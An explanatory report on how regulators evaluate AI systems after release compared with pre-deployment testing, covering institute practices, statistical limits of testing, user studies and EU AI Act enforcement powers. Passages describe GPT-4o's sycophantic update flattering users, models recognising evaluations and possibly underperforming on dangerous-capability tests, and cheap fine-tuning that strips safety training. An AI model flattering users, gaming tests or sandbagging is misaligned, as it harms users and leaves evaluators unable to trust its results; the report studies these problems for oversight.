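# How regulators evaluate AI systems after release, and how this differs from pre-deployment testing

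## What is downstream evaluation, and how does it differ from testing before release?

In downstream evaluation, a public authority assesses an AI system that people already use, in the setting where they use it. The authority may be a road-safety regulator, a medical-device agency or a consumer-protection body. In the EU, it may be a market surveillance authority, a national body that checks whether products on the market comply with the law. The authority examines how the system affects its users and people who never use it but whose treatment, income or safety depends on its output.

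In pre-deployment testing, the developer, a contractor or an AI safety institute examines a model or product before the public can use it, mostly under controlled conditions. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models, usually by agreement with developers and without the power to block a release.

Policy on advanced AI has concentrated on testing before release, and the word "evaluation" has no agreed meaning. The British Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) drew on interviews with 16 experts and a literature review. It found a narrow view of evaluation, which covers tests of a model and its outputs, and a broader view, which also covers a deployed model's effects on users and society. Only the broader view includes downstream evaluation.

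### One model in three settings

A model, such as a large language model, is the trained program that turns inputs into outputs. A system is the complete product built around one or more models, including its instructions, filters, tools, interface and data sources.

Suppose three systems use the same language model, which summarises text well. The company that trained the model runs a general chatbot on it. A software firm licenses it for a note-taking tool that listens to hospital consultations and drafts the entry for the patient's record. A contractor uses it in a tool that condenses claimants' files for caseworkers at a benefits office.

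A provider is the organisation that develops a model or system and puts it on the market. Here the AI company is the provider of the model and the chatbot, while the software firm and the contractor are providers of their own tools. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, as the hospital and the benefits office do. The setting is everything around the system that determines what its output leads to, including who reads the output, how much time they have, and who is affected by the result.

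Now suppose the model drops the word "not" from one summary in a thousand. A chatbot user gets one wrong sentence about a news article and can open the article to check. In the hospital, "does not tolerate penicillin" becomes "tolerates penicillin", and the patient's safety depends on whether a doctor notices the error before signing the draft. At the benefits office, "has not returned to work" becomes "has returned to work", and the claimant's payments end. The claimant doesn't use the system and may never see the summary.

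The model's error rate is the same in all three places. A test of the model could measure that rate, but not how often doctors miss the error or how many claimants lose money. To work those out, an investigator also needs to know the exposure, meaning the amount of use in which the failure could have occurred. A hospital group that records 200,000 consultations a year, with one summary for each, would get about 200 of these faulty drafts. An authority could learn little from twenty complaints about them without knowing that there were 200,000 consultations.

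*How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute (AISI), gives a similar example. A general-purpose model may make up a historical fact. The same weakness may lead a customer-service chatbot to make up a refund policy, and a system with the power to act may pay out the wrong refund. The guide therefore recommends testing a medical documentation system with summaries of realistic consultations rather than multiple-choice questions, which do not resemble the system's job.

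### Testing before release in 2026

Much pre-deployment testing consists of benchmarks and red teaming. A benchmark gives a score on a fixed set of questions or tasks, so that models can be compared. In red teaming, people act as attackers and try to make a system fail.

Government institutes use both and add other methods. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how the UK's AI Security Institute tested models in its first year, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. It started with automated question sets, using other language models to grade the answers against experts' marking schemes. In agent tests, it gave the model tools and a long task, such as finding a hidden "flag" in a target computer system. Domain experts red-teamed the models. In human uplift studies, the institute compared people who had AI help with people who had only existing tools, such as internet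 search.

The institute piloted these methods in tiers. Automated tests took a few days. A surprising result led to one or two weeks of closer work, or several weeks if the finding was serious. The institute's priorities were misuse (chemical, biological and cyber), effects on individuals and society, autonomous action, and the strength of safeguards. It thought the science was not yet mature enough to certify any system as safe, and it warned that automated testing "does not mirror real world usage".

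Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) that CAISI's 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continue in updated form.

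Britain has parallel arrangements. Microsoft agreed to testing by the UK institute as well, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. Google DeepMind (2025) had already promised the institute access to its proprietary models for joint research, alongside a wider statement of "shared intent" in DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025). (DSIT is the British science and technology ministry.)

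In the United States, developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards so that evaluators can see what a hostile actor could do with the underlying model. This makes sense for a national-security question, but it also means that the model being tested is deliberately different from anything a hospital or benefits office will install.

All of this is voluntary. Under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, developers can choose to give the US government access to certain powerful models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, quotes a clause stating that the order should not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* likewise describes the cybersecurity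 provisions as expanding voluntary oversight.

Outsiders can see little of the American work. Officials finalised the testing framework in August 2026, but the White House had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In November, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally.

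Testing is mandatory in some cases. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks, and some products, including medical devices, must undergo checks before sale.

### The two activities side by side

| | Pre-deployment testing | Downstream evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| **Object tested** | A model, sometimes without its safeguards, or a system not yet on sale | The released system as people use it, with the staff and routines around it |
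| **Question asked** | What can it do, and what could it help someone do? | What does it do to its users and to the people it judges? |
| **Inputs** | Benchmark questions, staged tasks, red-team attacks | Real cases, usage logs, complaints, and incident reports (records sent to an authority about a harm, failure or near miss) |
| **Standard of judgment** | Earlier models, human baselines, risk thresholds | Legal duties, comparable products, the same work without the system |
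| **Access** | Usually by agreement with the developer | By legal demand, through deployers, or as an ordinary customer |
| **Timing** | Often days or weeks, shortly before release | Any time after release, often once someone has reported harm |
| **Legal consequence** | Usually none directly; the developer decides what to do | Depends on the authority's powers; may include a recall, an order or a fine |

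An assessment becomes downstream evaluation when an authority takes account of the setting where the system is used, such as a hospital's patients, its doctors' habits, or caseworkers' deadlines. Timing alone does not distinguish it from testing before release. CAISI's agreements also cover assessment after deployment, and the British institute tests public models to get a baseline for new ones. An institute that runs its usual question set on a model already on sale is still testing only the model.

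Evaluators often find it hard to decide what standard to judge a system by, both before and after release. Singapore AISI suggests that they identify the failures that are unacceptable however rarely they occur, and judge the rest by comparison with earlier versions, similar systems or human performance. For the hospital tool, a reversed allergy warning would presumably be unacceptable at any frequency. Most other errors would be judged by comparison, since doctors who type their own notes also make mistakes.

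### Where the idea comes from

In May 2024, days before a summit of governments in Seoul, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) argued for evaluating AI systems in the settings where they are used, and criticised Britain's AI safety institute for concentrating on models. Developers could game the tests, it said, for instance by training on the questions. Small changes to a product could also alter a model's behaviour and undo its safety features, so testing one version might reveal little about the next. Its most fundamental objection was that safety is not an inherent property of an AI system that testers can measure in isolation from its use. Unlike testers of a drug or an aircraft engine, testers of a general-purpose language model do not have a good idea of how and where people will use it.

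They wanted the British institute to work with sector regulators on tests of particular products for particular uses, perhaps starting with tools the government was piloting. They also wanted new laws, with powers to compel access and block unsafe releases.

Part of this argument is now out of date. The researchers complained that three of the four major developers had failed to give the British institute the pre-release access it requested, but agreements in 2025 and 2026 have widened access on both sides of the Atlantic. The argument about where a system is used has held up better, because more access to a model does not provide information about the hospital ward that uses it.

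Downstream evaluation is less suited to deliberate misuse. A person who wants help with a biological weapon chooses the setting in which to use the model, and a regulator that waits for evidence from real use will act too late. For that kind of danger, testing what the model can do with its safeguards off is more relevant. The institute's researchers accepted that laboratory tests have value. In *Under the radar?*, they recommended evaluations that meet the needs of specific regulators, and they thought evaluations were currently more workable for investigating a particular model or company than as a condition of sale.

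Some months earlier, *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, had set out a fuller scheme with three layers of evaluation, each adding more context. The capability layer covers the system and its technical parts. The human interaction layer covers what people do with the system, whether they trust it too much, and for whom it works badly. The systemic impact layer covers the institutions, economy and environment around the system.

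In the running example, an evaluation at the capability layer measures how often the note-taking tool drops a "not". At the human interaction layer, an evaluator would watch doctors use the tool and count how many of these errors they catch, perhaps again after six months, when they have come to rely on it. At the systemic layer, an evaluator might measure the quality of care across a hospital group, or the number of people across a country who wrongly lost benefits.

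According to Weidinger and colleagues, the three layers do not follow one another in time, and evaluators can work at any of them at any stage. The first layer is therefore not the same as pre-deployment testing, and the other two are not the same as downstream evaluation. For example, a software firm can watch doctors use a prototype, and an authority can measure the error rate of a tool that has been on sale for years.

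Developers of general-purpose models can imagine likely uses and test for those before release, but Weidinger and colleagues hold that such early work "cannot replace downstream evaluation of actual use cases". The acceptable error rate also depends on the use. In their example, factual mistakes matter more in a product that gives people the news than in one that helps them write fiction.

The timing of evaluation involves a dilemma that David Collingridge described in the 1980s. Early evaluation can do more to shape a technology, but later evaluation can draw on better information about it. The dilemma is slightly less severe for software, because a provider can update a product after release, at some cost. Pre-release testing and downstream evaluation therefore have complementary weaknesses, which is one reason for proposals to combine them.

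Weidinger and colleagues give developers the main responsibility for evaluating capability. They consider the firms that build applications best placed to study human interaction, and governments and other outside bodies often best placed to study systemic impact. Outsiders may also study human interaction where the stakes are high. An authority investigating the hospital tool would have to rely on that exception, because whether doctors catch the errors is a question about human interaction. When the team surveyed evaluations of generative AI in October 2023, most assessed capability, and studies of human interaction or systemic impact were rare.

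### How it differs from a company's own monitoring

Providers and deployers watch their systems after release too. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a CAISI report that NIST published in March 2026 as AI 800-4, drew on three workshops and 87 papers to sort this activity into six categories. They define monitoring broadly, as any type of measurement once a system is in at least partial working operation. Applied to the hospital tool, the categories look like this:

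- **Functionality:** does the system continue to work as intended? The software firm might look for drift, a change in performance over time because inputs, users or surroundings have changed, as when a new clinic brings patients with unfamiliar accents.
- **Operational:** does the service stay up across its infrastructure? Slow servers and lost recordings belong here.
- **Human factors:** is the system transparent to the people who use it, and is its output good? The firm might count how often doctors correct a draft.
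- **Security:** can someone attack or misuse the tool?
- **Compliance:** does it adhere to the relevant laws, standards and guidelines?
- **Large-scale impacts:** does it promote "human flourishing"?

An authority could investigate under almost any of these headings, so subject matter does not distinguish its work from the company's. Rao and colleagues leave open who should monitor. Participants in their workshops asked how monitoring differs from an audit but did not settle on an answer.

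The practical difference is who chooses the question and who judges the result. If doctors correct fewer drafts each month, the drafts may have improved, or the doctors may have stopped reading them. The firm has a commercial reason to prefer the first explanation and no duty to an outsider to rule out the second. An authority with the power to obtain a sample of recordings could compare them with the signed notes to find out which explanation is right.

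The problem is clearest in compliance, because the company itself checks whether it is following the law. One workshop participant asked how anyone could trust internal compliance monitoring "when there are many compliance failures". Others pointed to weak incentives to report incidents and to how much relevant information companies treat as proprietary. Compliance and operational monitoring were also the two categories that received the least attention in the workshops and the literature.

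Companies can collect data continuously, which is a large advantage. An authority usually starts later, works from a sample, and often depends on the company's logs to know the exposure. But logs also have gaps. Rao and colleagues' report covered only measurements of a system and the components it interacts with directly, and left out broader social and economic indicators. At the benefits office, the contractor's logs would show that the tool produced a summary and that a caseworker opened it. Evidence that the claimant then fell behind on rent would have to come from elsewhere, such as an appeal file, a complaint or an interview.

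## What can tests before release not show?

### Rare failures

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice once in every 100,000 conversations, and its developer tests it on 10,000 conversations before release. The chance that none of them contains dangerous advice is 0.99999 to the power of 10,000, or about 90%, so the developer will probably not see the fault during testing. If the public then has 10 million conversations a day with the chatbot, the fault will occur about 100 times a day.

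Passing every test still gives some evidence about how often a system fails. If it passes all of n independent tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. If the failure rate is p, the chance of passing all n tests is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls as p rises, and the upper bound is the value of p at which it equals 5%. Taking natural logarithms of both sides of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05). When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

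For a system with 10 million uses a day, the rule works out like this:

| Tests, all passed | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 3,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |

A computer can run 300,000 tests quickly, but someone has to judge the answers. If a doctor took five minutes over each one, judging them all would take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work. A second language model could grade them much faster, but it would make its own mistakes and might miss the same problems as the first.

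Small products have the same problem. The hospital note-taking tool in the earlier example drops the word "not" from one summary in a thousand. A firm that checked 300 summaries would have about a 74% chance of finding no such error, and by the rule of three it could then claim only that the rate was below 1%. In a hospital group with 200,000 consultations a year, that could still mean up to 2,000 faulty summaries.

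The rule also assumes that the tests are independent, which they often aren't. A thousand questions that reword the same fifty cases provide much less information than a thousand unrelated cases. Rao and colleagues also note that AI systems can behave quite differently when given the same input twice, so a model that passes a test once may fail it on the next attempt.

Testers are more likely to find faults if they search for them deliberately instead of sampling at random. A good red team may find in an afternoon a fault that would not appear in 10,000 ordinary conversations. But this shows only that the fault exists. To find out how often ordinary users run into it, someone has to count failures in real use and divide by the total amount of use.

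### Inputs that the tests did not contain

The 3/n bound covers only inputs like the ones in the test. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, describe several ways real inputs can come to differ from the test inputs. The data may shift over time, users may change their behaviour in response to the system's outputs, and people may find unplanned uses. Their example of an unplanned use is Tay, a 2016 Microsoft chatbot that users quickly taught to post abuse.

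OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year before. The company had not made this use a primary focus. Test questions based on the earlier pattern of use would have included few such conversations, so even a perfect score would have been little evidence of how the model handled them.

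Running more tests of the same kind doesn't show how a system will handle inputs the developer didn't anticipate. The developer can add those inputs to its tests once it knows about them, but it usually learns about them from people using the system.

Medical exam questions have a related weakness. The question writer has already picked out the relevant facts and put them in order, which a patient using a chatbot has to do alone.

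### What people do with the system

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) is the best-known measurement of this problem. It reports a randomised Oxford study of 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student getting a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors separately listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

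The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. Each participant imagined being the patient, chose one of five actions from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that led to that choice. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

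On their own, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time, but people using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group did better, at 47%, according to heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
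| People using their usual sources | 47% | about 43% |

The transcripts suggest that the loss happened in two stages. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly 66% to 73% of cases when talking with users, well below their score when tested alone. This was partly because users left out information. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with only some of the relevant facts. Users supplied more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The second loss came when people chose which suggestions to believe. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and people's final lists were hardly more accurate than the suggestions as a whole.

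The models were also inconsistent. Two people sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues checked whether two of the usual tests would have predicted these results. One used 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. The models mostly passed, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the benchmark while the people using it scored below 20%.

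The researchers then replaced the participants with language models playing patients, a popular way to make tests more realistic. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people. Their choices also varied too little. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one. The simulated scores for naming conditions had no relationship to the human scores.

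Professionals have trouble as well. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI help than without it, and in both cases did worse than the AI alone. Staff may also respond to features of a product that a test of the model leaves out. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) gives the example of a hiring tool that ranks applications and affects recruiters partly through which ones it puts at the top of the screen. A tired recruiter may take the first few, even when the next ones score almost as high.

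One objection to the Oxford study is that its participants were paid £2.25 each to pretend they had symptoms. Someone with a real headache might describe it more fully, or might panic and describe it worse, so it's hard to say which way this biases the result. Another objection is that the data are from August to October 2024, and all three models are now old. The researchers expected newer models to score higher on benchmarks but thought it unclear whether real users would benefit.

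Later evidence is suggestive, but it does not include a repeat of the Oxford design with people and a 2026 model. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues measured how well laypeople judged the urgency of symptoms before and after getting help. With a language model, their accuracy barely changed, from 54.8% to 54.2%. With a symptom-assessment app, it rose from 53.2% to 64.5%. The app may have helped because such apps typically ask a series of questions, so the user doesn't have to guess what matters. One of the Oxford researchers wrote in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer models suggest the same problems remain.

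A trial in China could give a firmer answer. According to its registered design, in Veeva's *The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*, laypeople are randomly assigned either DeepSeek or a search engine. They choose a diagnosis and a level of care before and after using the tool, so the researchers can separate what people learned from what they already knew.

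Other researchers have tested newer models on the first stage of the problem, getting the facts, without human users. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), 32 models had to request clinical information one item at a time. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1% overall, and the average was 56.3%. More recent models did better, so these scores may understate what the latest ones can do. In *Hx2Dx* (2026), seven models had to piece together 1,000 cases through conversation, and the best reached a correct or partly correct diagnosis in 54.4%. Models seem to be improving at asking questions, but these scores don't show whether a frightened person will answer those questions well or act on the advice.

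A developer could run a study like Oxford's before launch, as Bean and colleagues recommend, so this limit applies more to the tests developers usually run than to pre-release testing in general. Habits that take months to form are harder to detect before release. A two-week trial of the hospital tool would show how carefully doctors read the drafts in their first two weeks, but not how that changes over the following months.

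### Changes after the test

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to roll out an update to GPT-4o, a model it had offered in ChatGPT since the previous May. The new version was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

The rollout finished on 25 April. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

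Before release, the update's scores on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which cover areas such as maths, coding and personality, generally looked good. In an A/B test, the company gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. Those who tried the new version seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a launch focused on harm by malicious users and on answers about high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. None of the launch evaluations measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

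Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the model's good test results and chose to launch, which it later said was the wrong decision.

The A/B test was realistic, since it used real people in the real product, but the problem was what OpenAI measured. The company had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and then treated users' approval as evidence that the update was good. Average approval would also hide serious harm to a few users. If one person in 10,000 was in a crisis and the model encouraged them to do something rash, the average would hardly change.

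Sycophancy can be tested before release, and OpenAI said it would add such tests to its launch process. But the company also conceded that it can't predict every issue, and that real use helps it spot subtle changes in tone or style.

The more basic difficulty for an outside tester is that the product keeps changing. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. With each new version, the tester has to restart the count of trials used in the rule of three, unless there is good reason to think the change could not affect the failure being tested for.

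A firm that licenses a model may also change it by giving it new instructions, connecting it to tools or fine-tuning it (training it further on the firm's own examples). *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an article from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, cites experiments in which a few hostile training examples were enough to get past a model's safety training. Removing the safeguards could cost as little as $200. The article also warns that added tools and supporting software can give a model dangerous abilities it did not have when its developer tested it.

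### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed laboratory emissions tests because their software detected when the cars were being tested and reduced emissions only then. The same cars polluted far more on the road. Vadlamani and colleagues cite the scandal as an example of how a firm can engineer a product to pass a benchmark.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a language model might come to do something similar without anyone intending it. Some of the text it learned from describes AI tests, and test scenarios often have a recognisable style. They may be oddly tidy, with invented company names and a convenient opportunity to misbehave.

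According to Rao and colleagues, some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that models behave differently in tests and in use. It is hard to give a single rate for how often models detect tests. Researchers can show a model a mix of test and real conversations and ask which is which, but this measures whether the model can distinguish them when asked, and it may not do so unprompted. Researchers can also count how often a model's written reasoning mentions a test, but a model may detect the signs of one without writing about them. Neither method establishes that the model would have acted differently if it had taken the situation for real.

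If a model does behave differently when it recognises a test, the results can mislead evaluators in two ways. The model may behave better than usual in a test of its conduct. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) raises the possibility that a model will do worse than it could in a test of dangerous abilities. Evaluators would then wrongly conclude that it lacks those abilities.

Running more tests does not solve the problem if a model can recognise them, because even a million clean results would show only how it behaves when it detects a test. Evaluators can try to make tests harder to recognise, for instance by building them from real conversations, and can compare test results with records of use. If a model never cuts corners in testing but regularly does so in a company's logs, it may have recognised the tests. Another, more ordinary explanation is that the users' tasks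 were different.

### What only early testing can do

Evidence from real use comes too late when the first failure might kill thousands of people, for example by helping someone make a dangerous pathogen. A clean record would also be weak evidence of safety. The rule of three assumes that uses are independent draws from the same population, but people who want to cause mass harm are few and choose when to act. A billion harmless conversations are therefore little evidence of what would happen if such a person used the system.

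Some releases can't be undone. OpenAI could withdraw its update because the model ran on computers that OpenAI controlled. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can't recall downloaded copies.

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describe how evaluators look for such dangers. The evaluators work out how a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks to stand in for the dangerous ones, and try to get the model to do the proxy tasks. If it can, the developer is supposed to respond, for example by delaying the release until it has dealt with the risk.

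If a model fails a proxy task, evaluators infer that it probably can't do the dangerous task. This inference is sound only if the evaluators have thought of all the relevant routes to harm, the proxy tests an ability a model would need to cause the harm, and the evaluators have drawn out everything the model can do.

The last condition explains why evaluators want a model without its safeguards. When a model with safeguards fails to explain how to culture a virus, it may lack the knowledge or it may be refusing to share it. Evaluators can rule out refusal by using a version that has had no safety training, and they can fine-tune it to bring out whatever knowledge it has. If they still can't get the information, an outsider who can reach the model only through a monitored service is unlikely to do better. An authority that tests a released chatbot as an ordinary customer gets the same refusals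 as other customers. It could later demand a version without safeguards, if the law allowed, but attackers would have had access to the product since its release.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers could potentially justify these assumptions for misuse by people. They are much more doubtful about models that might cause harm on their own, because these models could find routes that no human thought of or deliberately underperform during the test. They want regulators to make developers publish their assumptions and defend them to outside experts, and to halt development of high-risk systems if the defence is inadequate.

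Early testing also makes it easier to measure a product's effects and correct its faults. Bean and colleagues randomly assigned who used a chatbot, so they could attribute the difference between the groups to the chatbot. Once a product is on sale, people decide for themselves whether to use it. Those who ask a chatbot about chest pain may be younger or more anxious than those who call a doctor, and a regulator has to separate those differences from the product's effect. Faults are also easier to correct before release. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that a released model has to be corrected quickly, which rules out retraining it in full.

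For the most severe dangers, even a test just before release may come too late. CFG notes that someone could steal a dangerous model or release it by accident while the company is still testing it, and therefore argues for rules on which systems companies may build at all. In their safety plans, developers try to deal with this problem by watching for precursors, weaker abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. That gives them time to stop only if the precursors appear well in advance, and Barnett and Thiergart say that no method exists for predicting how large the gap will be, or whether there will be one.

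## What can authorities demand, and do they have the means to use it?

An authority would need several kinds of evidence to find out how often the hospital note-taking tool reverses an allergy warning and how often doctors sign the draft anyway. The software firm's documents would show what it tested before launch. Recordings and signed notes from the hospital would let the authority count the errors. With live access, its engineers could run their own consultations through the tool. An incident report might show that a patient had been harmed, and interviews could establish whether the firm's staff had seen the problem earlier. To protect patients, the authority would also need the power to make the firm correct or withdraw the tool.

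European and American laws each provide parts of this list. Some of the European parts do not apply yet.

### The AI Act's timetable

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. National authorities share enforcement with the European Commission, which acts through its AI Office. Marcelin (2026) calls this a hybrid model in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a European Parliament research note.

In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed both the division of work and the dates. The AI Office now has sole charge of a system if the same company or group of companies developed both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. It also has sole charge of AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include medical devices and other regulated products. In the running example, the AI Office would supervise the AI company's chatbot,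 while national authorities would supervise the hospital tool and the benefits tool because other firms built them on a licensed model.

The dates depend heavily on whether a system is "high-risk". The Act uses this term for systems in listed sensitive areas, such as hiring and access to public benefits, and for certain systems in regulated products, such as medical devices.

| Duty or power | Applies from |
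|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties of companies that provide general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Commission's power to question, evaluate and fine those companies | 2 August 2026 |
| National authorities' powers over systems that present a risk | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
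| Requirements for high-risk systems in the listed areas | 2 December 2027 (originally August 2026) |
| Requirements for high-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 (originally August 2027) |

The amendment's preamble gives two main reasons for the delay: technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities.

If a firm put a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the Act will cover it only once the firm significantly changes its design. Such systems must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest if they are meant for public authorities. A benefits office that bought its summarising tool in 2026 could therefore use it for almost four years before the high-risk rules applied.

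The contractor might also argue that the tool is not high-risk, since the Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for a human decision. The contractor would have to write down its reasons before selling the tool, and a national authority could ask to see them.

### Documents, data and source code

Article 74 of the AI Act applies the EU's market surveillance regulation, Regulation 2019/1020, to AI. That regulation lets market surveillance authorities demand technical documents and data, inspect premises without warning and obtain samples of a product. The AI Act also lets them do some of this remotely, which makes sense for software that runs on a distant server.

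Article 74 goes further for high-risk systems. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX*, a law firm's copy of the text before the 2026 changes, sets out authorities' right to full access to the provider's documentation and its training, validation and testing data sets. Authorities can also see the source code, but only if they need it to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements and have already tried and failed to settle the question from the documents and data.

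These data sets show how the provider developed the system, but they would not show how often doctors at a particular hospital missed an error last month. To find that out, an authority needs logs and patient records from the system's use. Other articles of the Act require high-risk systems to keep logs and providers to hand over the logs they control, but those articles have been postponed. Until they apply, an authority has to rely on its general market-surveillance powers or on other laws, such as those on medical devices or data protection.

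Article 77 lets bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, obtain information about AI systems. Before the amendment, they could ask directly for documents about high-risk systems in the listed areas. Now they ask the market surveillance authority, which must get the material from the company if necessary. The new wording is broader, covering "any information or documentation" held under the Act, but an equality body that suspects a hiring tool of discrimination has to wait for the market surveillance authority to act. It can still use any power it has under other laws to question the employer directly. If the documents do not settle the matter, it can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test of the high-risk system.

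The AI Office has the most detailed powers over the systems it supervises. It can send a company a "simple request" for information, which the company may decline, although it can be fined for a misleading answer. The Office can instead issue a formal decision, which the company must obey. During an inspection, its officials can enter business premises, copy records and question staff. The Office can also order a company to provide access to a system, explain how the system works, and keep data it might otherwise delete.

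If a company refuses, the Office can impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. For a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is about €1.4 million a day.

### Monitoring and incident reports

Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. The plan is part of the technical documentation, so an authority can obtain it and check whether the firm looked for the right problems. The Commission was going to set a binding template, but the European Parliament and Council replaced this with guidance, due by 2 September 2027, and a template that the preamble describes as voluntary. Plans may therefore differ between firms, which would make it harder for an authority to compare two hospital tools.

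Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, including deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers normally have 15 days to report after becoming aware of an incident, but only 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. The authority has 7 days to take appropriate measures.

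The provider's duty to report begins when it finds a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. In the hospital, someone would have to trace a patient's reaction to penicillin to a wrong note, and the note to a draft that had dropped a "not". The hospital would then have to tell the firm. If a doctor caught the error before signing, there would be no serious incident to report, although the system had made the same error. So even full compliance with Article 73 would give an authority only a partial count of errors, and the article does not require the firm to supply the number of consultations.

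For medical devices, the AI Act's reporting duty covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because device law has its own system for reporting injuries.

The amendment left the formal start date of Articles 72 and 73 at 2 August 2026. But both articles concern high-risk systems, and the rules that define this category do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. In practice, the firm behind the benefits tool does not yet have to monitor it or report incidents under the Act. Article 55, however, already requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office.

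### Orders to correct or withdraw a system

Article 79 sets out what a national authority does about a system that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights:

1. The authority evaluates whether the system complies with the Act. If fundamental rights are at risk, it works with the bodies that protect them.
2. If the system does not comply, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it, within 15 working days at most.
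3. If the company does not do enough, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country, and it informs the Commission and the other member states.
4. If none of them objects within three months, the EU treats the measure as justified, and the other countries must take appropriate measures too.

Under Article 82, an authority can also order changes to high-risk systems that comply with every requirement but still present a risk. This matters for downstream evaluation because a tool can pass all its checks and still do harm in a ward where nobody has time to read its drafts.

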